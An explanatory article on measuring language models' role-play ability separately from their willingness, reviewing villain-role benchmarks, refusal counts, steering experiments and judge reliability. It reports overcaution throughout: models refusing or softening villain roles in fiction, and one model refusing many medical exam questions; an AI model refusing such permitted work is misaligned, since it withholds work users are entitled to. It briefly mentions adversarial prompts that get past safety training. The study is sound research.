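# Separating role-play ability from willingness when comparing language model checkpoints

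## Why one role-play score mixes ability and willingness

Role-play, for a language model, means writing as a persona, a character with its own traits, views and manner, such as a medieval king or a grieving widow. Writers of games and interactive fiction rely on it, and researchers study it, often grading the result with a single score for how well the text fits the character. A low score has at least two possible causes. The model may lack the skill to write the character, or it may have the skill but decline the part. *Role-play ability* is how convincingly a model plays a persona when it tries to. *Willingness* is how readily it tries, regardless of the quality of the result.

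The distinction matters most when researchers compare versions of one model from different stages of training. Training can raise ability while lowering willingness, and a single score then shows only the net effect.

### Base models, post-training and checkpoints

Developers build a modern AI assistant in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents continue, using a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. A model that has only been pretrained is a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference optimisation (training towards answers that raters prefer) and reinforcement learning (training on a reward signal). Developers save copies of the model along the way, called *checkpoints*.

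A base model can write in many voices because the documents it learned from contain many. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic assistant. In the prompt, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. The model continues the story with David facing a dilemma and writing a lukewarm reference. To predict that continuation well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. A base model can also serve as a crude assistant if the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". The model then fills in the Assistant's next line as it would fill in David's.

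Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that post-training leaves this picture largely in place. Their hypothesis, the persona selection model, is that a model learns a distribution over characters in pretraining and that post-training narrows it. *The Persona Selection Model* formally treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Guesses about that character gain weight if they predicted the desired answer and lose weight if they predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation so far can shift which version of the Assistant appears. If this is right, a base model asked to play a villain writes only the villain, while a post-trained model writes an Assistant who has been asked to play one and who may be more or less willing to do so.

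This is a hypothesis. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, expresses confidence that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that the explanation is complete or will still hold as post-training grows. Some of the observations that Marks and colleagues report fit the idea that the Assistant is a character who appears only when the format calls for one. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file. Other observations fit less neatly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence in the human's turn, which said that a coin flip would decide between a dice problem, which the model tends to prefer, and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the outcome that led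 to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically split about evenly.

The coin test suggests that a post-trained model would keep some of the Assistant's preferences even outside the chat format. Presenting the villain's scene as a page of a novel therefore might not fully remove the model's reluctance to play the role.

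### What counts as trying

To say that a model *can* play a villain but does not, we need an account of ability on which a model can have an ability without displaying it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt one from the philosophy of human action, where a long tradition holds that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. In their version, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions (a prompt format, sampling settings and so on), this conditional holds reliably across test items: if aiming at X is the best explanation of the model's output, then the output succeeds at X.

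Harding and Sharadin use a behavioural test for "trying", a word they put in scare quotes and attach no will or intention to. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the experimenter changes something relevant to X, and stays the same when the experimenter changes something irrelevant. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add if replacing 23 with 24 changes the answer and replacing the plus sign with "the sum of" does not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gives the correct sum, but it fails the first half of the test, so its answer is not evidence that it can add.

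The test can be applied to role-play if raters compare portrayals rather than exact words, since two good performances of a character need not share a sentence. Suppose the prompt describes Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*, and the experimenter replaces him with Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*. If the model is attempting the persona, its speech should shift toward the new profile, but the character should stay the same when the experimenter only rewords the instruction. Harding and Sharadin concede that their test is coarse and that for some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input is relevant.

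A base model has not been trained to treat text as a request, so it has no policy of accepting or declining one. The thin definition of trying still applies, because the model attempts a persona whenever its continuation tracks the character's profile. But a non-attempt doesn't mean what it means in an assistant. If a base model continues a villain's profile as a cast list or computer code, it has predicted a different kind of document rather than declined the part. It can also produce the words of a refusal, since pretraining text may contain chatbots that refuse, but those words are also just a predicted continuation. A base model's rate of attempts therefore reflects what kind of document it predicts from the prompt, and calling a high rate "eagerness" would be a mistake.

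Harding and Sharadin use the conditional analysis to argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly changes how often a model tries to do something and leaves intact what it can do when it tries. Their reasons are that this training alters the parameters little compared with earlier training, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that the right prompt gets around it. Their claim is plausible for hate speech, their main example, but riskier to assume for role-play. Training a model to follow instructions may well make it better at holding a character, and Marks and colleagues call it very poorly understood how far post-training only draws out abilities the model already had. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to acquire chess skill from scratch. Because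 post-training may change both ability and willingness, a difference in a single role-play score between checkpoints could come from either, so the two need separate measurements.

Measuring ability and measuring willingness call for different prompts. To compare two models' abilities fairly, Harding and Sharadin recommend giving each model the conditions in which it does best, because the same prompt can hamper one model and not another. For example, a base model might get a script that already contains several scenes of the character's dialogue, while an assistant might get a plain instruction. This approach doesn't work for willingness, because an experimenter who keeps adjusting the prompt until the model accepts the part removes the reluctance they meant to measure. A willingness rate is specific to a prompt, so a comparison has to keep the request fixed, or at least report how the rate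 changes with the request.

Post-training could be so thorough that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt a villain. The conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet it seems odd to credit the model with the ability. Harding and Sharadin recognise this as an old objection to conditional analyses, illustrated by a nervous person who would dance well if she tried but cannot bring herself to try. They suggest counting only actions with a realistic probability of occurring. In practice, an experimenter with no attempts to grade has no evidence that the model has the skill or that it lacks it.

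### Five outcomes of a role-play prompt

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its test of villain role-play with a scene about King Joffrey. A royal procession passes through a starving city, the crowd turns hostile, and somebody throws filth at the king. A model given this prompt can produce roughly five kinds of output. The responses in the table are made up.

| Outcome | What the output looks like | What it is evidence about |
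|---|---|---|
| Convincing portrayal | Joffrey demands the culprit, threatens him and plainly enjoys it | Skill and willingness: both are present |
| Sanitised portrayal | Joffrey shouts a good deal, then lets everybody go home | Ambiguous |
| Refusal | The model drops the part, or never enters it, and declines to write the scene | Willingness; nothing about skill |
| Incoherence | The text loops or wanders, with no recognisable king in it | Mainly skill; little about willingness |
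| A character who declines in character | Joffrey announces that a king owes commoners no answer | Ambiguous |

Sanitised portrayals are the hardest to interpret because they look like acting. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced subtle malevolence with superficial aggression, which they attribute to safety training that discourages deceit and manipulation. They may be right, but a manipulative courtier is also harder to write than a shouting one, so a willing but weak writer would produce the same flat villain. Marks and colleagues describe a similar problem with a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The sentence reads the same whether the author wanted the character to be wrong or didn't know better.

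An in-character refusal can be excellent acting. If the scene calls for Joffrey to apologise to the crowd, he ought to refuse, and a rater should score the refusal as a convincing portrayal. But if the user asks what punishment he has in mind, haughty silence is suspicious, because Joffrey would happily go into detail. The model may be declining the request in Joffrey's voice. A rater can check this by asking the same character a harmless question. If he describes his crown at length and falls silent only about cruelty, that suggests the cause is willingness, whereas curt answers to everything suggest it is how the model understands the role.

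A single score flattens these differences. Yi and colleagues grade each portrayal on fidelity to the character alone, with another language model marking every inconsistency from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the marks, D_m the largest single mark and T the number of turns the character speaks. Suppose a model refuses in one turn and the grader records this as one severe inconsistency. The score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.5 + 0.15 = 2.15. Suppose another model plays the part in one turn, clumsily, with two inconsistencies of severity 3. It scores 5 − 3 − 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.85, below the model that never played the part. These marks are hypothetical, and a real grader might punish a refusal harder, but nothing in the formula prevents the result. The prompt does tell the model that it is an "expert actor", and Yi and colleagues regard this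 framing as critical for telling limits of skill from refusals. It may well reduce refusals. It cannot tell a grader whether a softened villain comes from reluctance or from weak writing, so their main result, a fall in average fidelity from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, leaves the cause open.

Other evaluations make the opposite error. Harding and Sharadin point to work by Zou and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are inputs built to get past a model's safety training. That work counts a test as a success if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, so it measures willingness almost entirely, not skill. This is a general problem in measuring *propensities*, the literature's word for systematic tendencies in behaviour. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that existing tests often conflate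 a model's tendencies with its capabilities or with its refusals.

### Splitting the score

If a rater records whether each output is an attempt as well as whether it convinces, the score splits into two factors:

P(convincing) = P(attempt) × P(convincing | attempt)

The first factor is the model's willingness under the given prompt, and the second is its skill, measured as the share of attempts that are convincing. The equation is exact because every convincing portrayal is also an attempt.

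The example below uses invented counts to show what separating ability from willingness can reveal. Two checkpoints of one model, a base model and its post-trained successor, receive the same 100 villain prompts.

| Outcome (invented counts) | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing portrayal | 37 | 48 |
| Sanitised portrayal | 8 | 8 |
| Declines in character, fit with the role unclear | 2 | 4 |
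| Incoherence | 50 | 0 |
| Refusal | 3 | 40 |

For now, we count every response except a refusal as an attempt. Of 100 prompts, the base model attempts 97 and convinces in 37, so its willingness is 97% and its skill is 37/97, or 38%. The post-trained model attempts 60 and convinces in 48, so its willingness is 60% and its skill is 80%. Willingness has fallen by more than a third and skill has more than doubled, but the total score shows only a rise from 37 to 48. A reader who sees only the totals would conclude that post-training made the model somewhat better at playing villains, and might also conclude that worries about over-cautious training are exaggerated. The total grew by a factor of 1.30, which is the product of 0.62 for willingness and 2.10 for skill.

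Quite different changes can produce the same total. A checkpoint that attempted all 100 prompts and was convincing in 48 would have the same score as this one, with no loss of willingness. If post-training had been a little stricter, so that the model attempted only 40 prompts and was convincing in 34, the total would have dropped from 37 to 34. Readers would naturally conclude that the model had become a worse actor, although its skill would have risen to 85%.

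Separating skill from willingness depends on the rule for what counts as an attempt, and that rule matters most for incoherent outputs. An incoherent output does not change recognisably with the character's profile, so it fails Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for an attempt and their protocol would discard it. Under that rule, the base model in the invented counts has 47 attempts, of which 37 are convincing. Its skill rises from 38% to 79%, level with the post-trained model's 80%, and its willingness drops to 47%, below the post-trained model's 60%. The post-trained model had looked more skilled and less willing than the base model, but now looks equally skilled and more willing, although the outputs are the same. The second conclusion is hard to believe when the base model is incoherent in half its scenes. Harding and Sharadin warn that evidence about ability weakens as the share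 of discarded outputs grows, and that conclusions drawn from a narrow range of attempts deserve caution. Comparisons that include a base model are safer if they report incoherence as a separate category and give skill and willingness both with incoherent outputs counted as attempts and with them discarded.

Sanitised portrayals raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a researcher counts the eight softened villains from each model as partial refusals, the post-trained model's willingness falls to 52% and its skill rises to 92%, while the base model's willingness becomes 89% and its skill 42%. The post-trained model is still less willing and more skilled than the base model, but only because the invented counts contain few such cases. Yi and colleagues' finding about superficial aggression suggests that real data may contain many.

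The second factor has a further problem that no rule for attempts removes, because the 38% and the 80% describe different sets of prompts. The base model attempted nearly all of them, while the post-trained model attempted 60, and probably not a random 60. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports this effect in reruns of classic psychology experiments on language models, with explicit refusals logged as a separate outcome. In one experiment, the model was asked to divide points between an arbitrary in-group and out-group. It refused far more often when the prompt contained no persona than when it contained one sentence describing an agreeable or disagreeable personality. The answers left for analysis were therefore selected differently in each condition. The study has a single author and ran this experiment on one model, but the statistical point does not depend on either.

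In the invented example, suppose that 60 of the prompts describe fairly mild villains and 40 describe vicious ones, and that the post-trained model attempted only the 60 mild ones. Suppose the base model attempted 58 of the mild prompts and was convincing in 30, and attempted 39 of the vicious ones and was convincing in 7. Its totals are still 97 attempts and 37 convincing performances, but its skill on the mild prompts alone is 30/58, or 52%. The like-for-like gain from post-training is then 28 percentage points, compared with 42 from the simple split. The post-trained model's outputs cannot show how it would play the 40 vicious characters.

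## Role-play benchmarks across released models

Most published role-play scores come from benchmarks of released assistants. In these benchmarks, every model plays the same characters, and another language model, the judge, scores the replies. The models differ in size, pretraining data and post-training, so a difference between two models' scores is weak evidence about the effect of any one stage of training. The benchmarks' methods are still worth studying because they differ in how they handle a model that refuses to play a character.

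### Counting refusals next to quality

*PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) is an early role-play benchmark that reports refusals in a separate column. One model plays a character, another plays a user, and judge models score 64 conversations per tested model for staying in character, entertainment and fluency. In the English table, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 4.65, but refused in 28% of its conversations. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had almost the same score, 4.63, and never refused. Claude 3 Opus had the best character score of the ten models listed, 4.75, and refused in 22% of its conversations.

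The two columns are not fully independent, because the judges give quality marks to every turn, including those they flag as containing a refusal. Refusals cannot have lowered Claude 3 Opus's average much. On a scale from 1 to 5, if it had refused throughout 22% of its conversations and got the lowest mark for them, it could have averaged at most 0.78 × 5 + 0.22 × 1 = 4.12, well below its actual 4.75. Either the refusals took up a few turns of conversations that the model otherwise played well, or the judges marked them leniently. Averaging only over unflagged turns would give a cleaner estimate of skill, although which turns count would then depend on what the model refused.

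The refusal ratio also depends on the prompt. Gusev told the models playing characters "Never refuse to answer", so the 28% refusal rate came despite an explicit instruction, and might well be higher without it. Gusev tested no base models, so the table can't show how post-training affected quality or refusals.

Some evaluations from 2026 also record refusals separately, but refusals do not count the same way in all of them. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for game characters in which a judge scores each reply 0 or 1. Two of its four single-turn metrics cover sexual and political requests, and a refusal scores 1 on both. This is reasonable for a commercial game character, but averaging these metrics with the one for knowledge of the game world would produce a number that rises when the model becomes more knowledgeable or less willing.

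A refusal may not come from the model under test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three places where a request can fail: a provider's filter on the input, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished output. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model wrote refusals to a further 6.2%, so the filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals. The same problem applies to any role-play benchmark run through a provider's servers, although these were not role-play prompts. If a researcher runs one checkpoint locally and its successor through a provider's filtered service, the filter's effect will look like a change in the model's willingness.

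Scoring refusals separately from quality can reverse a ranking. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), another study that does not involve role-play, Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, while three comparison models refused almost none. It got 96.6% of the questions it answered right. Counting refusals as wrong answers lowers its score to about 80%, compared with 94.3% to 96.0% for the other models. Across the benchmarks where Fable 5 refused often, scoring refusals separately moved it from last of the four models to first. This separation is easier on exam questions, which have a right answer, than in role-play, where a reply can fall somewhere between a refusal and an attempt.

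*RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests how well models keep to a specified role, and its rubric addresses this middle ground. For one antagonist in a game, the rubric lists showing genuine sympathy for the players, or becoming their adviser, as breaches of the role. A separate item covers leaving the fiction, for example by mentioning safety rules. The rubric therefore catches sanitised portrayals that a refusal count misses, but it doesn't show why the model softened the character.

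### Good characters as a baseline

The design of Moral RolePlay, a benchmark by Yi and colleagues, offers another way to assess willingness, though the benchmark does not count refusals. It contains 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains. The fidelity scores cover 18 model entries, with some models appearing both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

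The good characters can serve as a *benign-persona control*. A model has no obvious reason to decline Jean Valjean, so its score on paragons should mostly reflect skill. Suppose a model's score on good characters is a, its general skill at role-play. On villains it loses d points because villains are harder to write and r points because it is reluctant. Then

good score − villain score = a − (a − d − r) = d + r

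The subtraction removes general skill, but the result still combines difficulty and reluctance. If the difficulty d is the same for two models, subtracting one model's result from the other's removes difficulty too, leaving the difference in reluctance.

Ranking models by how much their scores drop from good characters to villains gives quite a different order from ranking them by villain score alone. The table shows Yi and colleagues' scores for seven models and the average of all 18 entries, along with the drops calculated from those scores.

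| Model | Rank on villains | Paragons | Flawed but good | Villains | Fall from paragons | Fall from flawed but good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.96 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 3.10 | 3.05 | 2.79 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 3.42 | 3.27 | 2.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 16 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.48 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
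| DeepSeek V3 | 17 | 3.26 | 3.09 | 2.41 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Max | 18 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of 18 | – | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.62 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks fourth on villains because it is good at characters in general, but its score drops more than the average model's from paragons to villains. Qwen3-Max ranks last on villains, but its score drops less than average because it is also weak on paragons. The villain ranking is therefore a poor measure of either model's reluctance to play villains.

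Yi and colleagues cite the low ranks of the Claude models, which they describe as known for strong safety alignment, as evidence that safety training disproportionately hurts the portrayal of villains. Comparing each model's villain score with its own paragon score gives this claim some support, though less than the ranks do. Scores fall from paragons to villains by an average of 0.72 for the four Claude entries and 0.56 for the other fourteen. But DeepSeek V3's score falls the most, and Grok 4 Fast's falls exactly as much as Claude Opus 4.1's. The largest average drop, 0.43, is between flawed but good characters and egoists, where Claude Opus 4.1's score drops by 0.45.

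The result also depends on which good characters serve as the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls 0.05 more than average when measured from paragons and 0.29 more when measured from flawed but good characters. The idea of the control gives no reason to prefer either baseline. The result also changes with reasoning switched on. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall from paragons grows from 0.64 to 0.81, while Qwen3-Max's shrinks from 0.71 to 0.50. Differences of a tenth of a point between models are therefore too small to interpret.

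For checkpoints, the control would compare the fall from paragon to villain score before a stage of training with the fall after it. In an invented example, the villain score stays at 2.6 while the paragon score rises from 2.9 to 3.2, so the fall doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. One explanation is that growing reluctance cancelled out a gain in skill at playing villains. Another is that the training improved only the model's skill at writing nice characters.

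Base models break the assumption that d is constant. A model that is incoherent in most scenes scores badly with every character, so its score falls little between heroes and villains. A coherent successor then shows a larger fall simply because it plays well enough for the type of character to affect its score. Before comparing falls, a researcher should check that the earlier checkpoint plays good characters reasonably well.

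### Reluctant or out of their depth?

Yi and colleagues' results for individual traits don't settle whether the villain gap comes from safety training or from the difficulty of writing villains. The average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the traits with the highest penalties included hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52), which are close to the opposite of what developers train an assistant to be. These results fit the safety training explanation. But loyalty in paragons had a penalty of 3.43, higher than the 3.33 for cruelty in villains, and no safety training discourages loyalty. Loyalty may be hard to show in a short scene, in which case difficulty alone can produce a penalty of this size.

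The penalties for individual villains support the same conclusion. Kate from *East of Eden* and Lilith from *City of Glass* are both listed as malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's average penalty is 3.70 and Lilith's is 1.89. A general aversion to those four traits should affect both characters, so much of the difference must come from something else, such as the scene or how much dialogue the character has.

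The size of the drop at each moral level does not fit either explanation well. Scores fall by 0.43 from flawed but good characters to egoists, then by only 0.09 from egoists to villains. If outright refusal were the main cause, the larger drop should come at villains, who try to hurt people. The drop at egoists could come from a broader training towards kindness and honesty, as Yi and colleagues interpret it, or from the extra difficulty of writing a character who hides what he wants. Scarcity of examples explains it less well, because egoists make up 27.5% of the portrayals in the full dataset, slightly more than paragons, while villains make up only 2.6%.

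Yi and colleagues' worked example shows how hard it is to tell inability from unwillingness by reading the text. In the original scene Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to seduce the paranoid king Erawan to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, turned this into a shouting match and lost 16 points. GLM-4.6 wrote a wary exchange of provocations and lost 8. The shouting fits Yi and colleagues' explanation, but the largest single deduction, 5 points, was for Maeve giving away the location of a key, which looks more like careless plotting than unwillingness. A model may also avoid writing a seduction for reasons unrelated to deceit.

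Yi and colleagues ran two checks on their result. The first compared two prompt wordings, "You are the character of" and "You are playing the role of". Villains scored 2.61 with the first and 2.60 with the second, so the choice between them does not explain the gap. Because the second wording puts more distance between the model and the villain, the similar scores are also mild evidence against a reluctance that depends on how closely the prompt identifies the two. The check does not test whether models are reluctant to write the content under either wording.

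The second check compared seven models with and without reasoning. Villains scored 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it. This is weak evidence against the difficulty explanation, because if villains were hard mainly because they need planning, time to plan should have helped. Yi and colleagues suggest that reasoning may instead make models more cautious. But caution about villainy would not explain why reasoning lowered the scores of flawed but good characters by 0.05, more than it lowered those of villains.

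Neither check isolated the effect of the expert-actor instruction, so how far it reduces refusals is unknown.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested the cause more directly. They wrote 211 character profiles, 106 moral and 105 immoral, similar in length and number of facts, and had five open-weight models play them. Immoral characters scored lower with every model, by 0.20 to 0.35 points in single-turn interviews. One of the five marks in the interview score is for "Toxicity Control", and if it rewards clean language, a villain who swears in character loses points. The other test, a multi-character scene, has no such mark, and immoral characters scored 5.89 to 9.22 points lower on it, with averages between about 19 and 45.

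Jun and colleagues tested whether the morality of the profile causes the gap by rewriting profiles to the opposite polarity. Qwen3-235B's score in the scene test fell 22.17 points when moral characters were made immoral and rose 3.47 when immoral characters were made moral. These changes differ greatly in size, and the drop is more than twice the model's ordinary gap of 8.40, so the rewriting probably damaged something besides the character's morals, perhaps how well the parts of the profile fit together. Stronger evidence comes from a narrower experiment, in which changing only the character's motivations, or only the stated morality or goal, still produced roughly half of the full effect.

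This shows that immoral content lowers the score, but a reluctant model and an unskilled one would both react in that way. Another of their experiments separates the two better. They generated each scene with two versions of the profile running side by side, the full one and a cleaned one without the immoral fields. For every candidate word they computed

steered score = z(full) + α × (z(full) − z(cleaned))

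where z is the log-probability of the word under each profile and α was 1. If a merciful word has a log-probability of −1.0 under the full profile and −0.5 under the cleaned one, its steered score is −1.5, so the model becomes less likely to write it. Words that the immoral fields favour become more likely.

This steering method raised the fidelity of Qwen3-8B's immoral characters from 6.39 to 14.38, and that of Mistral Small's from 15.78 to 24.38. Neither model was retrained, so both already had much of the ability needed to play villains more faithfully, and a lack of skill alone doesn't easily explain their lower original scores. On Qwen3-8B, steering raised the overall score for immoral characters from 18.88 to 22.57, while an instruction to stay in character raised it only to 19.70, and a version of the steering that removed randomly chosen fields raised it to 19.23.

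The result still does not show that safety training made the models hold back. A model might underuse the immoral parts of a profile because of its pretraining, and running the same method on a base model would help to settle this. Jun and colleagues found that one model's gap in the scene test widened during post-training, from 4.53 points before preference optimisation to 7.63 points after it. They add that the earlier gap need not come from alignment, since conflict, manipulation and harm may be inherently harder to model. The evidence suggests that some of the gap is a suppressed ability, that post-training can widen the gap, and that an unknown share of it comes from the difficulty of the material.

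### How far to trust the judges

All of these scores come from language model judges, and studies comparing such judges with human raters report very different levels of agreement. In Gusev's benchmark, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.46 for staying in character and 0.60 overall. The human annotators hardly agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). When annotators disagree this much, no judge can match their ratings closely.

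Newer judge models do better where human raters agree more. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), two people and GPT-5.1 rated replies to 200 queries. The two people's ratings correlated at 0.88, and the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.82 and 0.84, which makes the model almost as good as a second human rater.

A judge can also agree closely with human annotators simply because one model is preferred in nearly every sample. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) compared a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge with the majority vote of three annotators on long multi-scene role-play. In one pairing of models, the annotators preferred the same model in 95% of samples and the judge preferred it in all of them, so they agreed in 95%. A judge that always picked that model, regardless of the text, would have had the same agreement rate. Agreement figures are more informative when the two models are closely matched,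 as successive checkpoints often are.

Judges are less accurate on close calls. *CPO* (2025) collected 200 pairs of role-play dialogues, each labeled by five annotators. Even when all five agreed, the best judge, DeepSeek-R1, chose the same dialogue only 73.9% of the time, and accuracy fell as human agreement fell. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), three judges agreed moderately with one another on role-play, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.47, although their average tracked human rankings well.

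*RP-Bench*, an informal community project, had worse results. Its judges' rankings of models correlated negatively with the votes of 338 users (−0.31 to −0.07). This may be partly because they disagreed about what good role-play is, with users voting for the partner who was more fun and judges rewarding keeping to the rules. That disagreement doesn't explain why 64% of a judge's verdicts flipped when the developers showed it the same 168 pairs again with the order swapped.

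*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a more basic skill, identifying which character is speaking. It argues that a judge who cannot do this cannot say how well somebody plays that character. Each case presents a short exchange from a novel, a script or an instructional video and asks who spoke the second line, usually with four candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in 68.8% of cases, and people were right in 90.8%. The test excludes every case in which another model, Qwen-max, put more than 50% confidence in the right answer, so it favors cases that models find hard and probably overstates their general weakness. A benchmark judge also usually knows whom the model is meant to play. Still, a judge that misidentifies the speaker is likely to miss the difference between Maeve lying and Maeve being open.

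The benign-persona control works only if the judge's errors don't depend on the character's morals. A judge that scores every character 0.3 points too high leaves the drop in score from paragons to villains unchanged. A judge that favours pleasant characters exaggerates the drop, and one that accepts any shouting as villainy understates it. Jun and colleagues have two pieces of evidence against the first bias. Human raters found the same gap between moral and immoral characters in the same kind of output. The steering method, which makes villains nastier, also raised the villains' scores, when a judge that favoured pleasant characters should have lowered them. The second bias matters more for sanitised portrayals, since a judge that mistook Erawan's rage for menace would score a softened villain as a success. Testing for it would require human ratings of villains only, with loud and subtle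 portrayals of the same character compared side by side.

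## Base models given role-play instructions

A more direct way to study post-training than comparing released assistants is to give a base model and its own post-trained version the same written instruction and score both in the same way. The contest is still not quite fair, because only the assistant has learned to treat "You are a careless person" as a request. (Other tests drop the instruction and only ask a base model to continue a text.)

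### Scoring a persona sentence by sentence

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, gave the same persona instructions to twelve models, three of which they class as base models. The fifteen personas represent high, neutral and low levels of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). For extraversion, the personas are "extroverted", "neither extroverted nor introverted" and "introverted". The models answered interview questions, wrote an essay about how they would react to a situation, and wrote a social media post.

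Software split each response into sentences, and GPT-4o rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. If a sentence contained no information about the trait, GPT-4o marked it "none of the above" and the analysis dropped it. Three scores describe the remaining valid sentences:

- Accuracy is the share of valid sentences that fall in the right third of the scale. For a high persona, that means a rating of at least 3.67.
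- Internal consistency is 1 − SD/2, where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings within one response. A response that is half 5s and half 1s scores 0.
- Repeat consistency is 1 − EMD/2, where EMD (earth mover's distance) measures how far the ratings in one response would have to shift to match those in another response to the same prompt. Two identical sets of ratings score 1. If one response has only 5s and the next only 1s, the distance is 4 and the score is −1.

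Scoring each sentence picks up on-target writing that a single rating for the whole response misses. Mistral-7B, a base model, received the persona of an emotionally stable person whose friend has stopped answering emails. In its essay, the narrator phones, visits the friend's house, considers calling the police, and then buys flowers. The whole essay scores 3.6, just too low to count as emotionally stable, although 70% of its valid sentences are on target.

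The post-trained models did better on all three scores. Accuracy was 0.41 for Meta's Llama-3-8B and 0.65 for its post-trained version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Internal consistency rose from 0.60 to 0.70 and repeat consistency from 0.64 to 0.82. Mistral-7B and its Instruct version showed a similar pattern, with accuracy rising from 0.41 to 0.58. The gain in accuracy is the most informative result because neither consistency score takes the assigned persona into account. A model that wrote the same cheerful post every time would score high on consistency even if it had been told to play an introvert.

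### What the filter removes

The accuracy scores cover only the valid sentences, and the base models had far fewer of them. The table breaks down the Llama results by task, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures. The first counts every dropped sentence as a miss and is approximate because it multiplies two averages. The second is the difference between the average ratings for high and low personas, which can be at most 4.

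| Task and model | Accuracy on valid sentences | Valid sentences | Accuracy with dropped sentences as misses | Difference between high and low personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, base | 0.47 | 61% | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| Interview, Instruct | 0.77 | 95% | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| Essay, base | 0.37 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| Essay, Instruct | 0.58 | 68% | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Social media post, base | 0.40 | 55% | 0.22 | 0.4 |
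| Social media post, Instruct | 0.59 | 81% | 0.47 | 1.9 |

Excluding invalid sentences from the accuracy calculation favors the base model. Counting them as misses lowers the base model's average accuracy from 0.41 to about 0.23, and the Instruct model's from 0.65 to about 0.53. The Instruct model's lead grows from 0.24 to 0.30, and its accuracy rises from 1.6 to 2.3 times the base model's.

The share of valid sentences is a poor measure of coherence, because the filter also removes good sentences that say nothing about the trait, such as "What a whirlwind few weeks it's been!" It removed almost a third of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's essay sentences, and it is unlikely that a third of the model's prose was gibberish. Shin and colleagues link the base models' low share of valid sentences to a weaker ability to follow instructions, which is probably part of the explanation.

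Refusals have no separate category either. GPT-4o might drop a refusal as uninformative, or rate it as if the character had spoken. Claude 3 Sonnet, asked to play someone neither emotionally stable nor neurotic, described itself as a system that provides "well-reasoned outputs". GPT-4o rated all three sentences in the answer 5, the most emotionally stable rating. Claude got no credit because the target was neutral. If the assigned persona had been "emotionally stable", the same out-of-character answer would have counted as a perfect portrayal.

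The last column of the table is a better guide to whether the base model attempts the persona at all, because it shows whether the text changes when the persona does. In interviews, where the questions name the trait more or less directly ("Do you like order?"), the base model's answers do shift with the persona. Its essays and posts barely change. Llama-3-8B's posts averaged 3.82 for conscientiousness when it was given a conscientious persona and 4.01 when it was given a careless one. Its accuracy of 0.64 on the conscientious posts is therefore no evidence that it was playing the persona.

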